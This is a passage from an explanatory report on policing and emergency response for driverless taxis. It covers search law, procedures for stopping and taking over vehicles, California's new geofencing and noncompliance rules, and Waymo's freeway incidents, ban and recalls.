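A private search counts as police action if the person doing it is acting as the government's agent. The federal appeals court that covers California considers whether the authorities knew about the conduct and went along with it, and whether the private person meant to help the police or had reasons of their own. In United States v. Walther (1981), the court treated an airline employee as a government agent because he had opened a case in the hope of a reward from drug agents, who had paid him before. In United States v. Cleaveland (1994), it decided that an electricity company employee who checked a meter for stolen power while police waited nearby was not a government agent, because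 he had a legitimate business reason to be there.

Waymo looks more like the electricity company. It has its own reasons to remove someone with a gun, including protecting its cars and the people around them, even if its staff also want to help the police. The comparison could stop applying if a police department paid Waymo or arranged in advance for Waymo's staff to watch for particular crimes.

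The legal position is different if police ask for the diversion, because Waymo would then be carrying out a police stop remotely. In Brendlin v. California (2007), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver, so a passenger can challenge the stop in court.

A stop made at the request of police can be lawful, but the officers need grounds for it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1408. Affirmative Defense* describes the test as specific facts that objectively suggest the person may be involved in crime. If the company was watching the car on video and reported gunfire, that would very probably be enough. Officers acting only on a hunch about a passenger would not meet the test, and a court could exclude any evidence they found as a result.

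The disputed order of events in San Mateo therefore matters less than it might seem. If Waymo stopped the car before calling the police, the stop was probably a private act. If the police asked Waymo to stop the car, they had already heard about the gun and probably had grounds for the stop. In either case, the police had to be able to justify the search and the armed stop in the car park, because both were police action.

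Continued watching is harder to classify. Waymo staff kept updating the San Mateo officers. If staff keep a camera on someone because an officer asked them to, they are arguably searching on the officer's behalf. In Katz v. United States (1967), the Supreme Court used a taxi passenger as an example of someone the Fourth Amendment protects. But a passenger who knows that the company records the cabin has a weaker claim to privacy there, and an apparent shooting would probably excuse officers from getting a warrant.

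Companies can also face claims over what the police do next. In California, a private person may be liable for intentionally causing an arrest without a warrant, under the test in Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1403. False Arrest Without Warrant by Private Citizen* (2025). The San Mateo officers did not arrest the boys. Courts also generally distinguish between giving the police honest information and pressing them to arrest someone. That distinction protects a worker who reports "something that looks like a gun", but it may not protect one who exaggerates to get a faster response.

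### The taxi driver's mirror

Passengers may find it unfair for a company to watch them and stop their ride, even if the law allows it. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who compared cabin cameras to a taxi driver's mirror, told NPR that Waymo has a compelling interest in protecting its vehicles. If a car comes back with slashed cushions, the company will want to know who did it. A taxi driver would also tell passengers to stop having sex on the back seat, and few people would call that an invasion of privacy. On this view, the cameras replace supervision that passengers have always accepted.

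Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University pointed out that passengers in a driverless taxi don't see the recording devices, so nothing reminds them that they are being recorded. Schneier's comparison is a reasonable reply, since a taxi belongs to someone else and has never been as private as a passenger's own car. New users may also behave as they would in an ordinary taxi. NPR cited a Pew survey in which only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in a driverless car.

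But a mirror doesn't record anything, and passengers can see the driver using it. Companies could address much of Raicu's objection by showing passengers when they are being watched. Tesla already shows a green symbol on the touchscreen when the cabin camera is active. A symbol like this would be less useful in a Waymo, which records video during every trip, unless it also showed when a person was watching live.

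Alessandro Acquisti, who studies information technology at the MIT Sloan School of Management, is more concerned about consent. He doubts that companies remind passengers of the monitoring or fully explain how they will use the data. The companies can answer that their policies disclose the recording and that nobody has to take a driverless taxi. Mehta accepts that riders may technically have consented, but notes that most people don't read such policies closely.

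Passengers who agree to a camera that finds lost phones have not obviously agreed to let staff watch them and describe what they see to the police in real time. Before the first ride, Waymo could show a short notice that staff may watch live in an emergency, end the trip and call 911. This would be fairer than a clause in a long policy and would take Waymo little effort. It might also have deterred the San Mateo boys from bringing the toy.

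Acquisti also questions whether companies need to monitor people at all, since engineers could build privacy protections into the cars. Some monitoring is hard to give up, because a passenger who has collapsed cannot press a help button. But instead of storing the whole ride, the car's software could analyse the video on board, delete it within minutes, and open a live feed only if it detected a likely emergency or a passenger called for help. Waymo would lose some evidence of damage such as slashed cushions, and false alarms would still let a stranger see some passengers who didn't need help, but nobody would watch the other passengers' video.

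## How police and rescue crews stop and move a driverless taxi

An officer can usually stop a driverless taxi and keep it still without the company's help, but needs the company's permission to drive it away. In San Mateo, Waymo had already parked the taxi when officers approached. Elsewhere, officers have had to stop a moving taxi themselves or move one that was blocking the road.

The companies publish instructions for police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers its Jaguar cars, and a separate guide covers its Ojai vehicles. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) covers the Model Y but not the two-seat Cybercab. Zoox has a plan for its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel. An officer in San Francisco could need different procedures for a Waymo and a Zoox on the same shift.

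### Stopping the car and reaching the company

To pull over a Waymo, an officer drives up behind it with emergency lights flashing. The car should detect the lights, look for a safe place to stop, and stay there until the traffic stop ends. Tesla asks officers to use the siren as well. It warns that on a highway the car will move to the right lane and may then take some time to find somewhere to park.

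The officer then needs to talk to someone at the company. Waymo runs a 24-hour phone line for emergency crews, which officers can call by scanning a QR code on the car's front side windows. Buttons on the steering wheel also start a call. Waymo's staff can unlock the doors, lower the windows and tell the officer whether anyone is on board. A Tesla should start the call by itself and lower its front windows so the officer can speak to a representative from beside the car.

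Zoox tells officers to assume that anyone inside the taxi is only a rider and cannot speak for the company. This differs from an ordinary traffic stop, where an officer questions whoever is in the car.

Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has required a company's staff to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on the phone line and on the car's own audio link. According to the legal text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the law joins these options with "or", a company can apparently comply without any form of remote driving.

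### Keeping the car still

A stopped taxi may be about to set off again, and electric cars make little noise. The officer can ask Waymo's event response team to confirm that the car will stay where it is, or open a door, since a Waymo will not drive itself while any door is open. Waymo advises crews to leave a door open until they have switched the car off or cut its low-voltage power.

The car also stays put when it is in Park or its parking brake is on. But an officer can't work either control by hand while the automated driving system is running, so the door is much more useful. If the doors are locked, staff can unlock them remotely, and crews who need to get in immediately can break a window. A car can still roll with its driving system off, so crews should put chocks under the wheels.

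Tesla advises officers who cannot reach its staff to "cage" the car before touching it, by blocking the front, back and sides with objects its cameras can see. Presumably this works because the software won't drive into obstacles it detects. Caging takes more equipment than opening a door, but nobody has to reach into a car that might move.

Opening a door is a poor option when the passengers may be armed. In San Mateo, officers relied on Waymo to keep the car parked while they got into position, because they could have been shot walking up to it if the gun had been real.

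After a serious crash, crews can disable a car by cutting its low-voltage cables. On Waymo's Jaguar, they remove a section from each of two cables under the front hood. Cutting the cables can make the car harder to clear from the road, because the gear selector needs low-voltage power to come out of Park. The high-voltage battery remains dangerous after the cables are cut.

### Taking the wheel

To take manual control of a Waymo, an officer asks staff to authorise manual mode and provides proof of identity if asked. Until staff do so, the gear selector does not respond and the start button will not switch the car off. Being able to change gear confirms that the takeover has worked, and the officer can then drive the car like an ordinary Jaguar.

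This lock helps prevent theft, and it probably stopped a man who tried to steal an empty Waymo in Los Angeles in 2024. But it also delays police officers until staff answer the call and verify the caller's identity.

Tesla wants officers to first ask its staff to move the car remotely. If the staff cannot, a uniformed officer can hold a badge up to the camera on the pillar between the front and rear doors. Staff check the badge and then let the officer drive.

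If nobody can drive the car, a tow truck has to move it. Waymo recommends a flatbed, because towing the car with its wheels on the road can cause serious damage. In an emergency, crews who can't reach Waymo may use any appropriate means to get the car off the road, although doing so will probably damage its sensors.

### A taxi with no steering wheel

An officer cannot drive a Zoox robotaxi. Only the company's staff, remotely or at the scene, can switch off its automated driving system. If the vehicle can't move under its own power, someone must tow it.

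Moving a Zoox vehicle takes much more work than driving a car round the corner. The Zoox weighs 5,842 pounds (2,650 kg), and even the company's roadside team cannot release its parking brake. The crew chocks the wheels, attaches straps, slides a wheeled skate under each of the four tyres and winches the vehicle onto a flatbed. If no Zoox team member is available, a vehicle with push bumpers can move it out of the way, though this would presumably mean dragging it with the parking brake on.

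Getting people out is easier. Each door has an outside button that glows green when it will open the door and white when it will call a remote operator. If the buttons fail, rescuers can break the glass beside the door and pull up an emergency handle. After a crash, the powered doors should keep working for about five minutes.

The table compares the three companies' instructions for moving a car.

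| | Waymo (Jaguar) | Tesla (Model Y) | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that the driving system is off | The gear selector responds | Hazard lights flash at about twice the usual speed, and the screen shows no blue steering wheel | Lights on the end panels are orange, purple or unlit, not green |
| Officer can drive it | Yes, once staff authorise it | Yes, once staff have checked a badge | No |
| If the company cannot help | Use any appropriate means | Stabilise and tow it as usual | Use push bumpers |

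AB 1777 requires companies to give police and firefighters access to a car's manual override, but only if the car has one. Senate Bill 1246, which California's governor signed on September 30, 2026, covers cars without one. From July 2028, remote staff must be able to turn such a taxi off, make it move as an emergency official directs, or put it in neutral so that the official can move it. Neutral may prove the most useful, since a patrol car could then push the taxi without dragging its wheels.

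### The ambulance in Austin

Early on a Sunday morning in March 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger in Austin, Texas, tried to make a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting and stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* gives the timings from a bystander's video, which Waymo and the police confirmed.

The video lasts nearly two minutes. A woman pleads with the car to go, and a man suggests getting into it. About 30 seconds in, an officer arrives and scans the QR code with his phone. He gets access to the car about 30 seconds later and climbs into the front seat. With Waymo's staff on the line, he then takes nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

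The ambulance crew looked for another route, and police said the incident had no serious consequences. Austin's ambulance service told Axios that it trains its crews to deal with driverless cars that stop responding.

The procedure could hardly be expected to work better than this. An officer who knew about the code was close by, and Waymo answered promptly. It still took about a minute and a half from the scan to the garage, which can matter a great deal for someone with a gunshot wound.

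Waymo does not let remote staff drive its cars, so they did not move the car. They could only have suggested a path to a system that already had trouble balancing two things at once, according to Axios. Axios does not mention whether an agent suggested one. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted the system's difficulty with people's "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation". Waymo's 2 mph prompt, meant for reaching the shoulder of a fast road, would not have suited a car stuck in the middle of a U-turn either.

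A company that allows low-speed remote driving, as Tesla does, might have moved the car remotely. It is uncertain whether that would have been faster. The operator would have needed to connect to the car, understand on video a scene the officer could see through the window, and steer among frightened people and emergency vehicles.

Waymo could probably save time without remote driving. When an emergency vehicle is stuck behind one of its taxis, the event response team could open the call and prepare to authorise manual mode before anyone scans the code, so the officer would only have to identify himself. But Waymo would have to detect the blockage reliably, and its car had already failed to get out of an ambulance's way.

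### Who should move a stuck taxi

Police officers at a mass shooting have more urgent work than moving a driverless taxi. Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called blocking an ambulance in such an emergency "an unacceptable operational failure". He argued that a system that cannot handle sirens and flashing lights in a crisis should come off the road until the company proves it can.

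Others object to the division of labour. Conklin (2026), writing for an association of California cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, noted that existing law did not require companies to provide help at the scene, so local crews might have to resolve the problem. State Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote SB 1246, complained in a statement from his office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, that responders had to work out how to move "a vehicle they cannot operate".

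A case near Redwood City, California, supports that complaint better than Austin does. In August 2025 a driverless car became stranded near an active grass fire, and nobody could redirect it. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a statement from Senator Dave Cortese's office, says a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. It also mentions long waits on the companies' emergency lines. Cortese was promoting a bill and had reason to choose the worst examples, but a 30-minute delay near a fire is a serious failure even if it is rare. In Nashville, Tennessee, an officer moved a Waymo that was blocking a downtown intersection, which *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* calls an "increasingly familiar scenario".

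In its guide, Waymo promises to send its own roadside crews when needed. The company also says it has given in-person training to more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies. Police1 reported that Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association have launched a free online course for police, fire, ambulance and towing crews.

The training should make takeovers quicker, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about whose job this is, and if anything it prepares public employees to do more of the work. Waymo can reasonably reply that police officers have always moved broken-down cars, and that an officer already at the scene can nearly always move a car sooner than a company crew coming from across the city. That justifies asking an officer to clear a lane for an ambulance, but it is a weaker reason to leave an officer waiting with a car that has blocked a junction for half an hour,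 because by then the company has had time to send someone.

Motional avoids much of the problem by having staff accompany its cars in Nevada, either in the front seat or in another car directly behind. Motional (2026) tells emergency crews to speak to these staff first. A Motional employee could have reached the wheel in Austin within seconds. But paying someone to accompany each taxi removes most of the savings from not having a driver.

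American lawmakers and regulators have pushed companies to take on more of the work. In July 2026, NHTSA warned the companies to stop their cars from blocking emergency crews and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from San Mateo, introduced a bill to set national standards, and San Francisco leaders supported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

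Under California's SB 1246, from July 2028, companies will have to dispatch a local technician immediately after a crash, or when an emergency official asks for one. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of a June draft, these technicians could work for the company or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians, and their services could include towing.

An earlier draft of the law would have required technicians to respond within ten minutes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised that limit as arbitrary. The final law requires the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to set reasonable response times. That seems sensible, since a technician who can cross central San Francisco in ten minutes may need far longer to reach a rural highway.

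The penalties are weaker. Cities and counties will be able to sue, and courts can impose fines of up to $10,000 when a taxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A three-minute blockage like the one in Austin would not reach that threshold, even if a patient died because of it. The car near Redwood City might have escaped a fine too. The fines give companies a reason to fix the longest delays, but the response times the DMV sets will probably matter more for shorter ones.

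### The U-turn in San Bruno

Even when a driverless taxi obeys the police, there may be nobody to punish for a traffic offence. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn near the Caltrain railway station. The car yielded to their lights and siren, and the officers spoke to a remote representative through the car's audio link.

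The police did not write a ticket. They said they couldn't issue one for a moving violation because there was no human driver, and their citation forms did not allow for a driverless car, according to Particle News. Waymo said it was investigating and that it designs its driving system to follow traffic rules.

Ticketing the remote representative would have been unfair because, as far as anyone has reported, the software chose the U-turn and the representative only dealt with the police afterwards. Waymo was the obvious party to hold responsible, but traffic tickets are issued to drivers.

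### Notices of noncompliance

AB 1777 gives California officers a document for the company. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to its manufacturer, which for this purpose means the company behind the driving technology. (The same law lets officials order driverless cars out of an emergency area.)

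Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer at a traffic stop can tell the remote operator that a notice of noncompliance is coming and leave it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. If a company employee comes to the scene, the officer can hand them the notice. Officers can also send a notice to the company without stopping the car.

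The company must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer reasonably believes that the driving created a danger of injury, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. A company that misses a deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

Waymo keeps its vehicle documents in holders on the front sun visors, where officers can easily reach them once the doors are open. Tesla keeps them in the glove box and Zoox keeps them behind the charging port door, and officers need the company's staff to unlock either compartment.

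The company may also not find the paper notice right away. In November 2026 a Waymo drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). A notice behind a sun visor would be even easier to miss. Since the deadline starts when the company receives the notice, the officer should tell the remote operator about it during the stop and record the time. Sending an electronic copy straight to the DMV would be more reliable, and the department would not have to depend on a company to report its own offences.

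The DMV's instructions attach no fine to the new citation notices themselves, so FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* overstates the similarity when it describes them as mirroring the consequences that human drivers face. A notice mainly gives the department evidence. One illegal U-turn may not justify action against a permit, but 50 at similar junctions would suggest a software fault that affects the whole fleet. A restricted permit would give the company a much stronger reason to fix such a fault than a $200 ticket would.

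For that to work, the DMV has to look for patterns and act on them. There appears to be no public count of the notices officers have issued since July, so outsiders can't tell how often officers use the power or which offences they report. The department could publish monthly totals by company and type of offence, along with the miles each company drove, so that Waymo would not look worse simply because its fleet is much larger.

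The DMV can also impose much heavier penalties. On November 10, 2026, a camera caught a Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, Maxwell reported. Within a week, the department had banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Airport runs and trips between cities that now have to use slower roads will take longer and may lose Waymo customers, which is a much stronger incentive than a traffic ticket.

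## Keeping driverless taxis out of an emergency area

Police officers at the roadside can deal with one taxi at a time, but when a gas main breaks or a hillside catches fire, the fire service may want every driverless taxi out of the neighbourhood at once. Since July 1, 2026, California officials have been able to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, or to move them out, by sending an emergency geofencing message.

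These messages suit an emergency that stays in one place, but they do little to help a car that meets an officer directing traffic by hand or a patrol car slowing freeway traffic. In November 2026, after several Waymos had driven into closed freeway lanes and one had tried to get past a patrol car, California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways.

### What California's law requires

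The rule comes from Assembly Bill 1777, which also created notices of noncompliance. According to the text published by FindLaw, dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can send a message. They can identify the place by an address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary method, and they must state how long the restriction will last. The rule applies only to a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

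The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. At 25 mph, a car covers about 0.8 miles in that time, so a taxi three-quarters of a mile from a burning building could reach it before the company had to send any instruction.

The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave the area. Companies and other commenters objected that the California DMV's draft rule went further than the law, and the department agreed and narrowed the wording, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the rule for taxis in commercial service, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes.

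Public descriptions make the duty sound stronger than it is. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, refers to directives that "clear AVs from active emergency zones". Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported that cars already inside must exit. The message includes an instruction to leave, but a company meets the two-minute limit by sending it, even if a car takes 20 minutes to get out.

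This is reasonable, because a car can't leave a street that a fire engine is blocking. The department could still require companies to report when the last car left, which matters much more to fire crews than when the company sent its instruction.

Officials also have to prepare before an emergency. The office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), the bill's author, called the system "opt-in" geofencing. Once an official tells a company that they want to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information, so a fire department that first asks during a wildfire may not learn where to send its message before the fire is out.

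An earlier version of the bill required the official to tell the company once the emergency had cleared, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. In the final law, the official sets a duration at the start and can extend it. This way, a street won't stay closed to taxis for days because an official forgot to send a message. But if a busy official forgets to extend the duration, the cars may come back while crews are still working.

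A company that breaks the rules can lose its permit or have it restricted, normally after 30 days' written notice. It isn't clear how often officials have sent these messages since July, or how quickly the cars have left.

### From a message to a new route

Suppose a gas pipe starts leaking under a city intersection. The companies have not described their procedures in detail, so the steps below are based on the law's requirements and how these cars generally handle trip instructions.

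1. The fire captain wants driverless taxis kept at least two blocks away for 45 minutes. A dispatcher sends the intersection, the distance and the duration to each company that operates in the city.
2. Each company turns the message into a shape on its map. If the dispatcher sent only the intersection, the company would have to guess how far the area extends or call back to ask, with the two minutes already running.
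3. The company sends the restriction to its fleet, and the cars' software treats the streets inside the shape as closed.
4. Cars heading for the area plan a route around it, and cars inside look for a way out.
5. After 45 minutes the streets reopen to the taxis, unless the dispatcher has extended the restriction.

The restriction is a trip instruction sent to many cars at once, and most of them need only a slightly longer route. California's rules would count a worker who sends such an instruction as a remote assistant. The definition in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* for test vehicles covers more than responding to a car's requests for help with cones, and includes people who can give a car "revised goals and/or tasks".

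The law treats empty and occupied cars alike, but the company has different decisions to make for each.

| | Empty car | Car with passengers |
|---|---|---|
| On its way through the area | Drive around it | Drive around it and tell the passengers why the trip is longer |
| On its way to an address inside | Cancel the pickup or move it outside the area | Agree on a new dropoff with the passengers |
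| Already inside | Leave by the nearest open street | Leave with the passengers on board, unless getting out would be safer |

Passengers already inside the area are usually better off staying in the car, because it is taking them away from the danger. But someone whose child is at home two streets from the leak may want to get out at once. If the passenger presses "Pull over", that request conflicts with the fire service's instruction to leave the area, and the law doesn't address this conflict. A sensible company would have a staff member speak to the passenger and would not lock the doors.

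An exclusion area can also strand people who need a taxi to leave. Residents can walk two blocks from a gas leak, but some people fleeing a wildfire have no car and can't walk far. Officials could limit the problem by keeping the area small and naming a pickup point just outside it, where taxis could wait without blocking fire engines.

Some taxis will be unable to leave when instructed. If a fallen power line blocks a taxi's only way out, for example, the taxi should stop safely and wait for help. A police officer or a roadside crew may then have to drive it out manually.

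### Leaving downtown Los Angeles

The law was not yet in force on June 8, 2025, when people vandalised several Waymos and set them on fire during protests in downtown Los Angeles against federal immigration raids. Waymo removed its other cars from downtown and suspended service there. It cut back service again before the nationwide demonstrations planned for June 14.

Little is publicly known about how Waymo moved the remaining cars or what it told any passengers on board. The withdrawal shows that a company can close part of a city to its taxis without being ordered to. Waymo had an obvious reason to do so, because it owns the cars and several had just burned.

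Under the current law, an official could probably have sent a geofencing message on June 8, since burning cars in the street are an emergency. The law fits the June 14 demonstrations less well. Organisers had announced them in advance, so it would be hard to call them sudden or unexpected, at least until something went wrong. Companies will still have to decide for themselves how to handle events like these.

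A car surrounded by a crowd cannot follow an instruction to leave, so a company that waits for the first attack before withdrawing its cars may be too late to move those nearby. But withdrawing early leaves people downtown with fewer ways to get home.

### The patrol car on Interstate 280

A police officer on a freeway may have no time to send anyone a message. In a rolling traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that this opens a gap in the traffic ahead so crews can remove debris or clear a crash. The manoeuvre confused Hogan when he first saw it, after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

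On November 10, 2026, a Waymo caught behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to drive past it. The highway patrol held the car back, according to Hogan. Nobody was hurt. Barmann (2026) wrote in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that the car "couldn't recognize" the blockade.

The software may have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake, but this isn't clear. Each time a weaving patrol car crosses to one side, it leaves open road on the other, and software that doesn't recognize why the police are weaving could treat that space as a chance to pass. A Waymo should pull over when an officer comes up behind it with lights flashing, but in a traffic break the lights are in front and the car should keep following them slowly.

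Remote assistance would have been little use, because a car may never send a request to an agent if its software calculates a high chance that it can pass. On a freeway, the agent's answer could easily come too late.

Hogan thought the result would probably not have been too bad if the car had got through, because Waymos are good at avoiding collisions. That is some reassurance, but the police hold traffic back because they believe the road ahead may not be safe. People who have been told that no cars are coming may be on foot in the lanes, and they should not have to rely on the car to avoid hitting them.

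### Seven months of closed lanes

Waymo's cars had been driving into construction zones since the spring. The DMV was at least as concerned about this as about the traffic break that made the headlines.

In Phoenix, Waymos drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted its freeway driving there while it worked on a fix. On May 18, seven more Waymos, including the one carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancé, entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended all freeway driving the next day, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

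Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might have driven between the cones to avoid merging traffic. As in the 2025 school bus recall, the software put a reasonable aim ahead of a more important one.

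On June 16, Waymo began updating its cars with software meant to detect when a car was in a construction zone and to avoid entering one, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The cars later returned to the freeways, where the problem recurred.

At least eight Waymos entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On November 6, Waymo sent another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

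The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the update was meant partly to steer cars away from known closures, though Waymo may have changed more than that. If so, it worked much like an exclusion area and had the same weakness, which is that a company can route its cars only around closures it knows about. Road crews sometimes close a lane earlier than planned or in a different place, and the car then has to detect the cones itself.

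### The ban and the national pause

The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, the day after the traffic break, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction became public on November 17. The department gave two reasons, according to press reports summarised in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three Waymos had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to get past the patrol car.

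The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Under its rules, this means a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that a severe injury will get worse, if the department waits until it finishes investigating. The finding lets it restrict a permit immediately instead of giving 30 days' notice.

Waymo could argue that the evidence doesn't meet that test. It said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected to the closed lanes, and 11 entries in about six weeks may be few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake. It would help to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers do this per freeway mile, but there doesn't seem to be a public comparison.

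The department's decision still looks reasonable. By November 11 Waymo had updated its software at least twice to address the problem, but cars were still entering closed lanes days after the second update. They endangered road workers each night, while the ban mostly meant some delay for passengers.

A company has five days to request a hearing after an immediate restriction, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, Waymo must show the department how it has fixed the problem, so there is no fixed end date. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* also reported that it would last until the company corrected the issues.

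California's order did not apply in other states, but on November 17 Waymo paused freeway driving across the country. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The wider pause made sense because a car that misreads cones in Burlingame could presumably misread them in Phoenix, as the April incidents had shown. Waymo had also stopped its freeway rides in California once before in 2026.

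### Two recalls and one finished remedy

On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls with the federal vehicle safety regulator. One covers closed freeway lanes, and the other covers intersections where a person directs traffic, which Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) calls "manual traffic control".

The recall affects all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June recall. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The closed-lane incidents in the autumn involved both the fifth and the sixth, so the newer sensors had evidently not solved the problem.

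A recall of this kind doesn't take the cars off the road. Waymo owns them and can send new software to the whole fleet, so the taxis keep working on city streets. The two problems had reached different stages by late November:

- For hand-directed intersections, Waymo had reportedly already installed an update. Rivers describes the fault as cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.
- For closed freeway lanes, Waymo had no final remedy. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported on November 28 that the cars were staying off freeways for the time being.

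Waymo called the recalls "standard steps" in testing and refining its technology as it moves into more complex conditions. It also said its data confirmed that its cars reduce the kinds of crashes that human impairment and distraction cause. That may well be true of its driving overall, but it doesn't answer a complaint about closed lanes, because a car with an excellent overall record can still endanger a road crew.

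The DMV's rules also allow it to immediately suspend any vehicles subject to an open federal recall of their driving system. Since the recall covers the whole fleet, the department could apparently have taken every driverless Waymo in California off the road. Instead, it banned them only from freeways, where the fault occurs.

### What an officer's hand can tell a car

The freeway ban is in effect a very large exclusion area. While it lasts, it should protect crews working in closed freeway lanes, but it doesn't protect an officer standing at a city intersection, because Waymo's taxis still drive through city intersections every day. Fixing the problem behind the second recall requires the cars to get better at understanding people.

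A geofencing message can only be used to clear cars from an area or keep them out of it. An officer directing traffic after a crash needs to tell one car to wait, wave the next through a red light and send a third down the wrong side of the road around a fire hose. These instructions change every few seconds, so by the time a company had sent its fleet a message about the first car, the officer might have waved 20 others through.

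Excluding an area also works poorly when the emergency is moving. If a traffic break travels at 25 mph, the patrol car will be about 0.8 miles further on when the company's two minutes run out. An official could exclude several miles of freeway in advance, but that would turn away taxis that could have safely followed the police, and a taxi already on that stretch would still have to deal with the break.

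Even a well-planned exclusion area depends on driverless taxis following police gestures. Police often stand at its edge to turn traffic away, and cars leaving the area have to get past them. If an officer blocks the nearest exit and points down a side street, a car that relies only on its map may keep trying to use the exit.

Hogan notes that the car may lose sight of the person directing traffic, that this person may not be a police officer, and that an officer may send the car somewhere it isn't allowed to go. The last problem has been a practical one in California since November. An officer clearing a street there could wave a Waymo onto a freeway ramp, and the driving system would then have to either disobey the officer or violate its permit.

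When the signals conflict, stopping is usually safer. If the traffic light is green and an officer is holding up a hand, a car that waits may annoy the drivers behind it, but one that goes could hit someone. The fault in the recall was the more dangerous kind because the cars did not stay stopped. But waiting can also cause harm, since a taxi that ignores an officer waving it forward can block an ambulance's route.

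Remote agents could help with the slower cases. A stopped car could send video of the officer to an agent, who would judge whether the gesture means go. The agent might be wrong, as the agent in Michigan was about the school bus in Austin, or the officer might change the signal before the answer arrives. Before moving, the car should therefore check that the officer is still giving the same signal.

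When conditions force a driverless heavy truck off its planned route, California's DMV rules require the truck's remote staff to follow the directions of first responders and traffic control workers. With a driverless taxi, an officer first has to reach the company's staff by phone or through the car's audio link, which is hard to do while directing traffic with both hands.

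## What happens when staff or connections are overwhelmed

Police officers who need to talk to a taxi company and stopped taxis that need help both have to wait until a staff member is free. The wait is usually short. Waymo can share a small pool of agents among thousands of cars because the cars seldom need help at the same time. But a power cut or a flood can leave hundreds of cars needing help within minutes, and the pool may then be far too small.

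### A queue of 1,000 cars

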